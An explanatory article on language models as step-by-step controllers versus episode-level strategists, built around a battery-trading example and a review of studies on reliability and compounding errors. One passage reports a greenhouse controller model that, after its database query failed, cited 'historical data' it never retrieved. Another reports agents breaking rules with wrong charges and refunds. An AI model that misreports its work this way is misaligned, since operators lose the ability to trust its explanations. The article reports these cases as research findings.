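# Language models as per-step controllers and as episode-level strategists: reliability, speed and safety

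## What is the difference between choosing every action and setting a strategy for an episode?

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Developers now use such models to run tasks that take many decisions in a row, such as playing a game, operating a phone, directing a robot or trading electricity. They do this in two broad ways. In per-step control, the software calls the model at every step, and the model's answer is the next action. With an episode-level strategy, the model writes a plan, a handful of settings or a program for the whole run in advance, and ordinary code carries it out.

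### Sequential decision tasks

Both arrangements deal with the same kind of problem, which has a standard vocabulary in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the field, defines the terms. A task proceeds in steps. At each step, the agent (the decision-maker) receives the state (a description of the current situation) and selects an action. The environment (everything outside the agent) responds with a new state and a number called the reward. A step is one round of observing, acting and seeing what changed, and it need not last a fixed time.

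An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a single game or one trip through a maze, after which the task resets. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over the episode. Choosing the action with the largest immediate reward can conflict with this aim, because that action may rule out better ones later.

A policy is any rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. The rule may be random, learned or very crude. For example, "always turn left" is a policy for a maze.

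The available actions usually change with the state. A chess player, for example, has fewer legal moves when the king is in check. F(s) is the set of feasible actions in state s, those that the rules or physics of the task allow. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that can search or wait when its battery is high, and search, wait or recharge when it is low. They leave recharging out of the first set because it would be foolish, although the robot could do it, so an action set may reflect a designer's judgement as well as hard limits. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible set for robots in general as the actions for which the body can reach the target without a collision, the motors can produce the motion, the risk stays within bounds, and the time available at that step is sufficient.

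The agent often sees only part of the state. For example, *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated agent that explores rooms but observes only the objects in its field of view. The agent has to remember what it has passed and estimate the rest.

### A battery as the worked example

A battery that trades electricity earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Tapia and Dvorkin (2026) model this as a sequential decision problem with limits on the stored energy and the charging rate in *Reachability Guarantees for Energy Arbitrage*. A version simple enough to work through by hand goes as follows.

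The battery holds 100 kWh and charges or discharges at up to 25 kW. A controller sets the battery's power every quarter hour, so a one-day episode has 96 steps. Each step moves at most 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 kWh, so filling the battery from empty takes at least 16 steps, or four hours. The example assumes that the battery gives back all the energy it takes in.

The state consists of the time, the charge e and the current price p. The action a is the energy moved during the step, positive for charging and negative for discharging. The next charge is then e + a, and the reward is −p × a. At €0.08 per kWh a full step of charging costs €0.50, and at €0.24 a full step of discharging earns €1.50. The feasible set is

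F(s) = all a from −min(6.25, e) to min(6.25, 100 − e).

When the battery holds 50 kWh, only the power limit constrains it. At 98 kWh it can take in only 2 kWh more, and at zero it cannot discharge. An order to "charge at 25 kW" can therefore be feasible at nine in the morning but not at noon if the battery has filled up in between.

The example's quarter-hour step matches practice in Europe, where the coupled day-ahead electricity market moved to 15-minute units for delivery from 1 October 2025 (SDAC, 2025). In a day-ahead auction, an operator learns all 96 prices the day before. The example instead uses a real-time market, which is harder because each price appears only when its quarter hour begins.

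### How a language model becomes a policy

A language model reads and writes text, so its input and output must both be translated before it can control anything. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a system that operates phone apps. A context function turns the history of observations and actions into a prompt, cutting or summarising the history where it grows too long. The model then generates tokens, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Finally, a parser, which is deterministic code, extracts the action from the generated text. If h is the history, ψ the context function, y the generated text and ξ the parser, the model draws y given ψ(h), and the action is a = ξ(y).

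For the battery, the prompt might contain the time (14:15), the charge (62.5 kWh), the price (€0.21) and a request for a power setting. The model might write two sentences about the likely evening peak and then "discharge 25". The parser drops the sentences and sends the battery only an action of −6.25 kWh.

Prompts commonly list the permitted actions, as Aghzal and colleagues point out, because the model could otherwise write anything. The model can still depart from the list. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) marks an output as invalid if the parser cannot read it or if the action is infeasible. For example, the battery's parser cannot read "sell a fair amount". It can read "charge 25", but that action is infeasible when the battery is full. Constrained decoding, which blocks format-breaking tokens as the model writes, is aimed at unreadable output. A feasibility wrapper,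 a layer of code between the model and the environment, catches infeasible actions.

The word "episode" has two meanings in this literature. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually treat each token as an action and each complete response as an episode (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). By that convention, running the battery step by step for a day would be 96 episodes of perhaps a few hundred actions each, whereas in control it is one episode of 96 actions. The distinction matters because a small change in tokens can produce a very different action. Gurjar and colleagues contrast "open the wooden door" with "open the wooden box", which differ by one token but lead to different places.

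### The ReAct loop

The usual pattern for per-step control with a language model comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. A model could reason its way to an answer without checking anything in the outside world, or it could issue actions with little explicit reasoning about the goal. ReAct alternates the two. The model writes a thought and then an action, the environment returns an observation, and all three go into the prompt for the next round.

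Formally, the method enlarges the action set A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An output from A changes the environment and returns an observation. An output from L is a thought, which does neither but stays in the context and influences what the model writes next. Two of the researchers, Yao and Cao (2022), list typical uses of thoughts in a blog post of the same title: breaking a goal into parts, tracking progress, and adjusting the plan when something goes wrong.

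One of the original test environments, ALFWorld, is a household simulated in text. The model carries out tasks, such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, by issuing commands like "go to coffeetable 1" and "take paper 2". A task can involve more than 50 locations and more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model. The examples for question answering had a thought before every action, whereas in ALFWorld thoughts were sparse and the model chose when to write one.

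The ReAct paper acknowledges building on Inner Monologue, an earlier robot system that fed text about the outcome of each action back to the model. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) still describes tight think-act-observe loops as a common default for executing tool calls. The model's outputs have become more regular since 2022. In many current systems, the model issues one structured call with named fields per turn and chooses the next call after seeing the result.

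### How much one call decides

Per-step control is at one end of the spectrum that *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses to describe how a model can direct a robot. The paper puts SayCan, a 2022 system, at that end. In SayCan, the model scores each skill on a fixed menu, a second learned function estimates whether that skill can succeed from the current state, and the robot performs the skill with the best combined score. At the other end is Code as Policies, in which the model writes a Python program that queries the cameras, does the geometry and calls the motor functions.

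A model can also choose several actions in one call, which falls between choosing each action separately and setting a strategy for the whole episode. Otani and colleagues use the term planning horizon for the number of steps an agent plans before execution. With a horizon of one, the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. With a full horizon, it writes the entire sequence from the initial request, code executes it, and the software calls the model again only if something fails. The model then receives the same history that a step-by-step agent would have at that point, but all at once instead of after each action.

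A parameter set differs from a plan, which is a list of actions, because other code has to turn the parameters into actions. *MetaStrategy* (2026) applies this idea to a ranking system. The model produces one complete bundle of choices within a predefined schema, which lists the fields and their allowed values, and deterministic code converts the bundle into operating parameters. In Language to Rewards, a robotics system that Li and colleagues discuss, the model sets the parameters of a reward, which in effect defines what the robot should try to achieve, while a fast controller works out the motions in real time.

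When the strategy is a program, the model also writes the decision logic. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), the model writes a Python program that, once finished, controls the rolling of metal. The model drafts three strategies in words, selects one and implements it. The software then runs the program on eight scenarios and returns detailed scores, which the model can use to diagnose what went wrong.

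For the battery, the range looks like this:

| What one call produces | Example | Model calls per day |
|---|---|---|
| One action | "Discharge at 25 kW" for the next quarter hour | 96 |
| A short sequence | Power settings for the next four quarter hours | 24 |
| A full plan | A list of 96 power settings | 1 |
| A parameter set | A buying price, a selling price and a reserve | 1 |
| A program | Code that reads time, price and charge and returns a setting | 1 |

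The last three rows each need only one call to the model, but they behave differently during the day. The list of 96 settings is a policy that depends only on the clock, so the battery sells at 18:00 even if the price turns out to be low. The parameter set and the program produce policies that respond to the state at every step, even though the model has already finished. The executor is the code or fast controller that turns a strategy into an action at each step. The model therefore writes the policy, or the part of it that the designers left open, rather than being the policy as it is in per-step control.

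What counts as an "action" is therefore partly a choice. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria, whose agent chooses target temperatures and stirring rates and leaves the heaters and motors to lower-level controllers. One could likewise treat the battery's daily strategy as a single action in a task whose steps last a day. Reserving "action" for what the battery does in a quarter hour helps keep the two levels distinct.

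### How often, and how freely

How often the software calls the model is separate from how much freedom the model's output has. The two are easy to confuse because the familiar cases pair frequent calls with small outputs and rare calls with large ones. But a model called every quarter hour might have to pick one of three words, "charge", "hold" or "discharge", or it might be free to write and run new code each time. A model called once a day might write a program of any length, or it might set a bounded strategy by filling in three numbers within ranges that the designers fixed beforehand.

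The replanning interval is the number of steps between one strategy and the next. If the model revises its three numbers at every step, it runs 96 times a day, as often as in per-step control, but it still doesn't control the battery directly. It could bring about a sale by lowering the selling price, but only within the permitted range, and the executor would still work out how much to sell.

How often a model plans is a separate question from whether it chooses every action. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) includes one prompt that tells the model to output only its next action, and another that asks for a high-level plan at regular intervals. Both are per-step control, because the model still chooses actions one at a time. The plan is text that the model can read in later calls, and no code executes it.

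### The battery under both arrangements

Under per-step control the battery needs 96 model calls. Each prompt gives the time, the charge and the price, and each answer sets the power for one quarter hour.

The strategy needs one call before the day begins. Say the model answers with a buying price of €0.08, a selling price of €0.20 and a reserve of 20 kWh. At every step the executor then applies a fixed rule:

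- If the price is at or below €0.08, charge by 6.25 kWh or by whatever room is left, whichever is smaller.
- If the price is at or above €0.20 and the charge exceeds 20 kWh, discharge by 6.25 kWh or down to the reserve, whichever is smaller.
- Otherwise do nothing.

At 2 a.m., when the price is €0.07 and the battery holds 30 kWh, it takes in a full 6.25 kWh. At 7 p.m., when the price is €0.24 and the battery holds 24 kWh, it sells 4 kWh and stops at the reserve.

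Rules of this kind predate language models. Tapia and Dvorkin call them threshold policies and note that each threshold has a direct operational meaning. Their thresholds also vary with the time and the charge, unlike those in the three-number version. The reserve resembles a rule that California's grid operator introduced in 2022, which required certain batteries to hold back part of their energy for peak demand and the evening ramp. That rule lapsed the following year.

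Suppose a power station fails at three in the afternoon and the price jumps to €0.90. Since this is above €0.20, the executor sells 6.25 kWh per step until it reaches the reserve or the price falls back. A model called at that step could do the same. If its prompt included the news of the failure, it could also hold the energy for a still higher price at six, or sell the 20 kWh reserve as well. Under the daily strategy, the model can't choose either of these options until its next call.

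## How reliable are language models when they choose every action?

Under per-step control, a day of battery trading depends on 96 answers from the model. Some may be unparseable, some may name an infeasible action, and others may name a feasible but poor one. For example, selling the whole charge at €0.12 in the morning breaks no rule, but it leaves nothing to sell at €0.24 in the evening. The model can also be inconsistent, making a profit in one run and a loss in the next when given the same prices. This shows only when the run is repeated.

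Code can detect an unparseable or infeasible answer as soon as it arrives, but a poor action passes the same checks as a good one. Detecting inconsistency requires multiple runs.

### Feasible actions can still be poor

In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) measured how far feasible moves can fall short of good ones. Lucca wrote a new two-player strategy game so that no model could have seen it in training. The players spread across an island of hexagons, buy units and capture cities. A referee program ended a model's turn whenever the model made a move that was infeasible or could not be parsed.

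When two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, wrote their moves as free text, 98% of their decisions were invalid. Three quarters of Llama's invalid moves were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, although the prompt included the rule against it. Lucca then gave the models a numbered list of the legal moves and accepted only a number from that list. Invalid moves fell to zero, but both models still played worse than chance. Against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, Llama won 5 of 50 games and Ministral won 1. Both lost all 50 games against an opponent that followed a priority list a few lines long.

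One reason is that the models ended their turns early. Llama took 0.9 actions per turn before ending it and Ministral took 0.4, while the random player took 2.8. "End turn" was always last in the list, so Lucca repeated the test with the order shuffled, using Llama and a 7B Qwen model on a local machine. Neither did distinguishably better. The study included no frontier model, and its result doesn't hold for every model that chooses from a list. A model built to return probabilities over a set of options, instead of text, beat the random player in all 50 games and nearly matched the priority list.

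Stronger general models make fewer poor moves, but still make some. In a small game that *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses as a test, Gemini 3 Flash erred on about 0.5% of its moves and most other models on 4% to 12%. Illegal moves were rare. GPT-5 nano twice failed to give a legal move, and GPT-OSS failed eight times. The paper also tests three models it classes as frontier on Connect Four. They won every game against a random player but none against a tree search, a program that tries out many continuations before each move. They lasted only 10.3 moves on average against the tree search, whereas each player makes at least 20 when both play perfectly.

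### Whole plans against single steps

A final score can't show which failure ended a run. Identifying it requires checking every action against the rules of the task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) did this for 50 tasks specified in PDDL, a formal language that lists the preconditions and effects of every action. The models saw only an English description, while a validator used the PDDL version to determine whether each action was feasible, whether the final state met the goal, and whether a solution existed.

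The tasks came from five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with a two-gripper robot, delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, assigning traffic to servers, and assigning patients to hospital beds. Each domain had eight solvable tasks and two impossible ones. The shortest solutions ranged from 2 to 63 actions. Nothing in the tasks was random or hidden, so bad luck can't explain a failure.

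The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers chose models not trained for long reasoning because they were testing prompting methods that others had designed for such models.

In the offline part of the study, a model wrote a complete plan and the validator checked it once. The researchers tested six prompting strategies on four models and 50 tasks, for a total of 1,200 episodes. In the online part, the model made one tool call at a time, either to inspect the world or to act on it. The researchers ran another 600 episodes with three designs: plain ReAct, ReAct with written reflections on past errors, and ReAct with a second call to the same model to review each proposed action.

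The researchers ended an online episode after a single infeasible action because such an action could be unsafe or physically impossible in a deployed system. They also counted a whole written plan as invalid if it contained one infeasible action. A badly formed tool call, however, only returned an error message.

The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Whole plan, plain prompt | Whole plan, best prompt | Step by step, best design |
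|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Every model solved fewer tasks acting step by step than it did by writing a plan, even when the plan came from a plain prompt. GPT-4o did best, solving 31 of 40 tasks when the prompt asked it to reason in words before writing the plan. It solved 16 when acting step by step. The 95% intervals for these results, 65–90% and 25–55%, don't overlap. No model solved more tasks with reflections or the reviewing call than with plain ReAct.

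These models failed mostly because they lost track of which actions were possible. Infeasible actions ended about two thirds of the step-by-step episodes on solvable tasks and accounted for 84% of the failures. They also caused most of the failures in the written plans. Only 1.3% of the plans could not be parsed, and few were feasible throughout but missed the goal. With its best prompt, GPT-4o wrote a fully feasible plan for 80% of the tasks and reached the goal in 77.5%.

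The instructions advised the agents to query the current state when unsure. Each query used one call, and the budget allowed for one before every action. But an average episode had 5.8 actions and only 0.5 state queries. Only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh state query, and in 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never queried the state. The reviewing call didn't help, since it was given the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state. Its rejections also used up calls, so 15% of episodes with the reviewing call on solvable tasks ran out of budget, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct.

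The models also recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 involved one task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. In 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks, a model wrongly gave up only once. An agent that misses impossible tasks, told to empty a full battery within an hour, would start discharging it instead of pointing out that this takes four hours. Models that reason more may do better, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, recognised only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking tasks.

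### Why acting should never do worse than planning ahead

The gap between the two arrangements is odd, because an agent that acts step by step can always write a complete plan first and then follow it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues formalize this observation in a short proof.

Take any offline planner, and suppose that c inspection calls are enough to reveal everything in its written description of the task. Now build an agent that does the following:

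1. It makes the c inspection calls.
2. It runs the planner internally on what it has learned and obtains a plan of n actions.
3. It performs the n actions in order and then declares the task finished. If the planner answered that the task is unsolvable, the agent declares that instead.

The run takes at most c + n + 1 calls. The environment is deterministic and starts in the state the planner assumed, so each action of a valid plan is feasible when the agent reaches it, and the agent ends in the plan's final state. The agent therefore does at least as well as the planner as long as c + n + 1 is within the budget.

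In this benchmark c is 4, and the budget is three times the length of the shortest solution or 20 calls, whichever is larger. A task with a ten-action solution allows 30 calls, and the agent in the proof needs 15. Every successful written plan in the study would have fit within its budget. The shortfall therefore came from the agent rather than the environment. The agent here includes the way the software presented the task, what the model chose to inspect, and when it committed to an action.

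The evidence doesn't show which of these was the cause. Rare inspection can't fully explain the result, because the offline planners never inspected anything and still did better. The researchers think it more likely that the agents committed to single actions before working out a complete plan. That is plausible but untested, because none of the three designs made the agent write out a full plan before acting.

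Two features of the study favour planning ahead. First, an episode ends at the first infeasible action, so the model can't see an error and correct it, which is the main advantage of per-step control. The researchers acknowledge that a rule that only reported such errors would favour the online agents. Second, the study's world has no surprises, so a plan never goes out of date, whereas the battery's list of 96 settings can. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

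### Navigation, scheduling and process control

Models that reason at length before answering are much better at single steps. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, had nine models steer a simulated robot across a 19 × 21 grid. Each call produced one move up, down, left or right. The robot knew its own position and the goal's, but it discovered walls only within a 5 × 5 window around itself, and a run failed if the robot had not reached the goal within 400 steps. The table shows how often some of the models reached the goal, and their average number of steps, when the prompt included five worked examples.

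| Model | One barrier (shortest path 26) | S-shaped channel (25) | Maze (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%, 26 steps | 100%, 44 steps | 100%, 32 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100%, 28 steps | 100%, 46 steps | 100%, 40 steps |
| GPT-5-mini | 100%, 28 steps | 0% | 100%, 50 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31%, 160 steps | 8%, 183 steps | 54%, 123 steps |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38%, 91 steps | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 8%, 282 steps | 3%, 316 steps | 8%, 283 steps |

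The remaining problem for GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B is inefficiency. Some of their extra steps are unavoidable, since no one can know the shortest path through a maze before seeing it, and the study didn't compare the models with a conventional route planner that had the same limited view. The weaker models failed outright. Many favoured "up" and "right", got stuck in corners and repeated the same moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred. The prompt contained only the current and previous maps because longer histories had caused looping and distraction, but this left the models with no record of going in circles. Results could also depend on small changes to the prompt. On the easiest map, Llama reached the goal every time without the worked examples, but only 38% of the time with them.

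*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested language models in a simulated factory where jobs keep arriving and machines break down. At each decision, the model assigned waiting work to a machine. The environment removed inadmissible choices beforehand, so the test measured only how well the model chose among the rest. On 70 test cases, ten small or inexpensive models finished the work between 1.01% and 1.93% later than the best known schedule for each case. The paper also tested 24 fixed rules of the kind factories already use, such as "take the shortest job first". By the same measure, the best rule finished 1.11% late, the median rule 1.94% and the worst 51.52%. The best model, Qwen3-8B, was statistically indistinguishable from the best rule. Calling a model at every decision therefore avoided the long delays caused by the worst rule, but a good fixed rule performed about as well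 without any model calls.

Cao and colleagues also report that putting more information in the prompt can worsen the agent's performance. The agent finished 0.65% late on average when the prompt contained summary statistics, and 1.66% late when it contained full structural detail. This finding is uncertain, because the standard error of the second figure is about one percentage point and the medians, 0.25% and 0.35%, are close. A few very bad runs probably account for most of the difference.

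Errors can matter less in physical processes, because a slightly wrong setting does little harm before the next reading. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) had GPT-4o run the heater and fan of a small greenhouse with a live plant inside. Given only the target, indoor and outdoor temperatures, the model kept the indoor temperature reasonably close to the target. Some versions could also consult past data or a predictive model, which changed how they controlled the equipment more than it reduced their error. No version was both the most accurate and the most sparing in its use of the equipment. Rasheed and colleagues compared the versions only with one another, so their results don't show whether an ordinary thermostat would have done as well.

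One of their examples shows how a model can give a plausible explanation for a poor action. The model was told to raise the temperature of a greenhouse from 28.4°C to 31°C using records of an earlier experiment. The database query failed, but the model still set the heater to 75%, turned on the fan, which cools the greenhouse, and cited "historical data" that it had never retrieved. Both settings were within the permitted range.

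### Consistency between runs

An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran every task five times in a step-by-step loop. The tasks were 165 research and file-handling problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench.

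An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it solves the task. The overall score is the average across all tasks. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves each task in 80% of runs has a consistency of 0.36. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but an operator can learn which tasks to hand over only with the first agent.

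Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions from run to run, but in a different order. This would be serious for a battery, because making the same number of purchases and sales at different hours can turn a profit into a loss. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

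Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, with twelve measures in all. The other three are:

- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. Most models coped well with tool failures and altered data formats. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still lowered the accuracy of many.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. On average the match has improved. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated and still gives no hint of which runs to check. On GAIA, the newer models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.
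- Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. The evidence is limited to these two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the same team's summary, distinguishes between assistants whose work a person reviews and systems that act unattended. It describes 90% success with unpredictable failures as unacceptable for unattended systems, which usually include per-step controllers of batteries or robots.

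Language models also behave inconsistently when controlling real robots. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to choose one skill at a time, such as "navigate" or "pick", for an indoor robot with an arm and for a farm robot. They ran demonstrations and did not report success rates. The model behaved suboptimally in ways that varied between runs, disregarded instructions and was strongly affected by the wording of the prompt. Sometimes it explained how to do a task and then did nothing, so they added a second model to check the log for real attempts. Moving the system to the other robot was comparatively easy, and mostly meant rewriting the prompt and reconnecting the skills.

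### Where per-step control works in late 2026

The strongest models have changed greatly since these studies. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal by acting, and the test compares the number of actions this takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two newest models in the reliability study. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. By November, the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

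ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detail on how such a model plays. GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned to make next. With OpenAI's own system for carrying reasoning over from one request to the next, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

When its earlier reasoning was carried over, Astra scored 99.9% at best and at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. When the software passed on only the notes that the model chose to keep, it scored 62.7% at best and 17.5% at low effort. A controller that starts almost afresh at each step can therefore perform far below the model's capability.

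The best models now control each step well in turn-based tasks with fixed rules and a discoverable goal, when they have time to think and an intact memory of earlier steps. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. Success in them may not carry over to a factory with breakdowns or a market with unknown prices. The scheduling and greenhouse results above come from older or cheaper models, so they may not show how the best models would perform in such settings.

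Price also matters, because calling a model at every step gives operators a reason to choose a cheap one. On the same leaderboard, two inexpensive models from October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 2.8% and 5.8%.

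## Why do mistakes add up over a long run of steps?

A day of battery trading has 96 steps, so a controller that chooses correctly at 99 steps in 100 makes about one mistake a day. Whether that mistake ruins the day's trading depends mostly on what happens after it.

### The arithmetic of an unbroken run

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual calculation. It assumes that every step has the same accuracy, p, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and that the model never repairs an error, so a single error fails the whole task. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting t steps right is p^t.

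The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Chance of 96 steps without error | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 38% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 91% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,930 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so making errors ten times rarer makes the horizon ten times longer. On a test of single steps, the same improvement from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

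### Does the risk stay the same throughout a task?

Ord (2025) applied the same idea to real research and engineering tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measuring each task's length by the time a person would need. A constant chance of failure per minute of that time fitted the data well, which would give each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

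In February 2026 Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls with time. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6. If k is 0.6, an agent succeeds on 84% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, where the constant-rate model predicts 93%, and on 35% of tasks twice as long as that horizon, where the model predicts 25%. An operator who needs high reliability should therefore expect a shorter usable horizon than the constant-rate model suggests.

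The failure rate among the remaining runs can fall at later steps even if the agent doesn't become safer as it works. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 99.9% of the time on the other half. At the first step, 5% of runs fail. By the fiftieth, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have already failed, so only about 0.15% of the remaining runs fail at each step, although the risk within each task never changed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of the kind Ord used can't distinguish this sorting effect from a real decline in risk within each task. The curves are even compatible with a risk that rises during each task.

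Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared accuracy on only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those shared steps. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. Step accuracy measured on short tasks can therefore overestimate step accuracy on long ones, even before any mistake has occurred.

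### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues show how accuracy can fall during a run. They wanted to separate execution (carrying out a plan) from planning. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and reported the new total. The model did not have to plan, because the words it received determined each step, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge it needed.

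The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would have a 50% chance. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task needed no extra knowledge.

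The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these, but they struggled when they also had to keep track of the total. Their accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. This measure counts whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, so an early error didn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more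 likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

A plausible reason is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, got worse as the planted errors increased.

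In this test, earlier mistakes didn't reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the software removed old reasoning from the history, so either the training or this removal could explain the result. Prompting Gemma3 models to work step by step didn't stop earlier mistakes from affecting later answers. Neither did telling models to recheck their earlier totals, which used up the context faster and introduced new arithmetic errors.

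Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models increasing numbers of words at once to find the most that each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

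These figures are for 2025 models, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. The single-turn test also differs from per-step control, because in the test the model sees all the inputs at once and answers once. Running a battery is closer to the multi-turn test.

### Do reasoning models still repeat their mistakes?

Later studies suggest that this fix is incomplete. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance fell by 10–20%, and new attempts tended to contain errors structurally similar to the old ones. The effect persisted when the model received outside feedback, and even when it correctly checked the earlier attempt. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models are far more accurate than ordinary ones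 but also do worse after earlier errors. This second result is only a correlation, since a hard problem can cause both early and late errors.

The findings may be compatible. In the running-sum task, a reasoning model could ignore its old answers and work from the inputs. A failed attempt at the same problem is harder to ignore because it looks useful.

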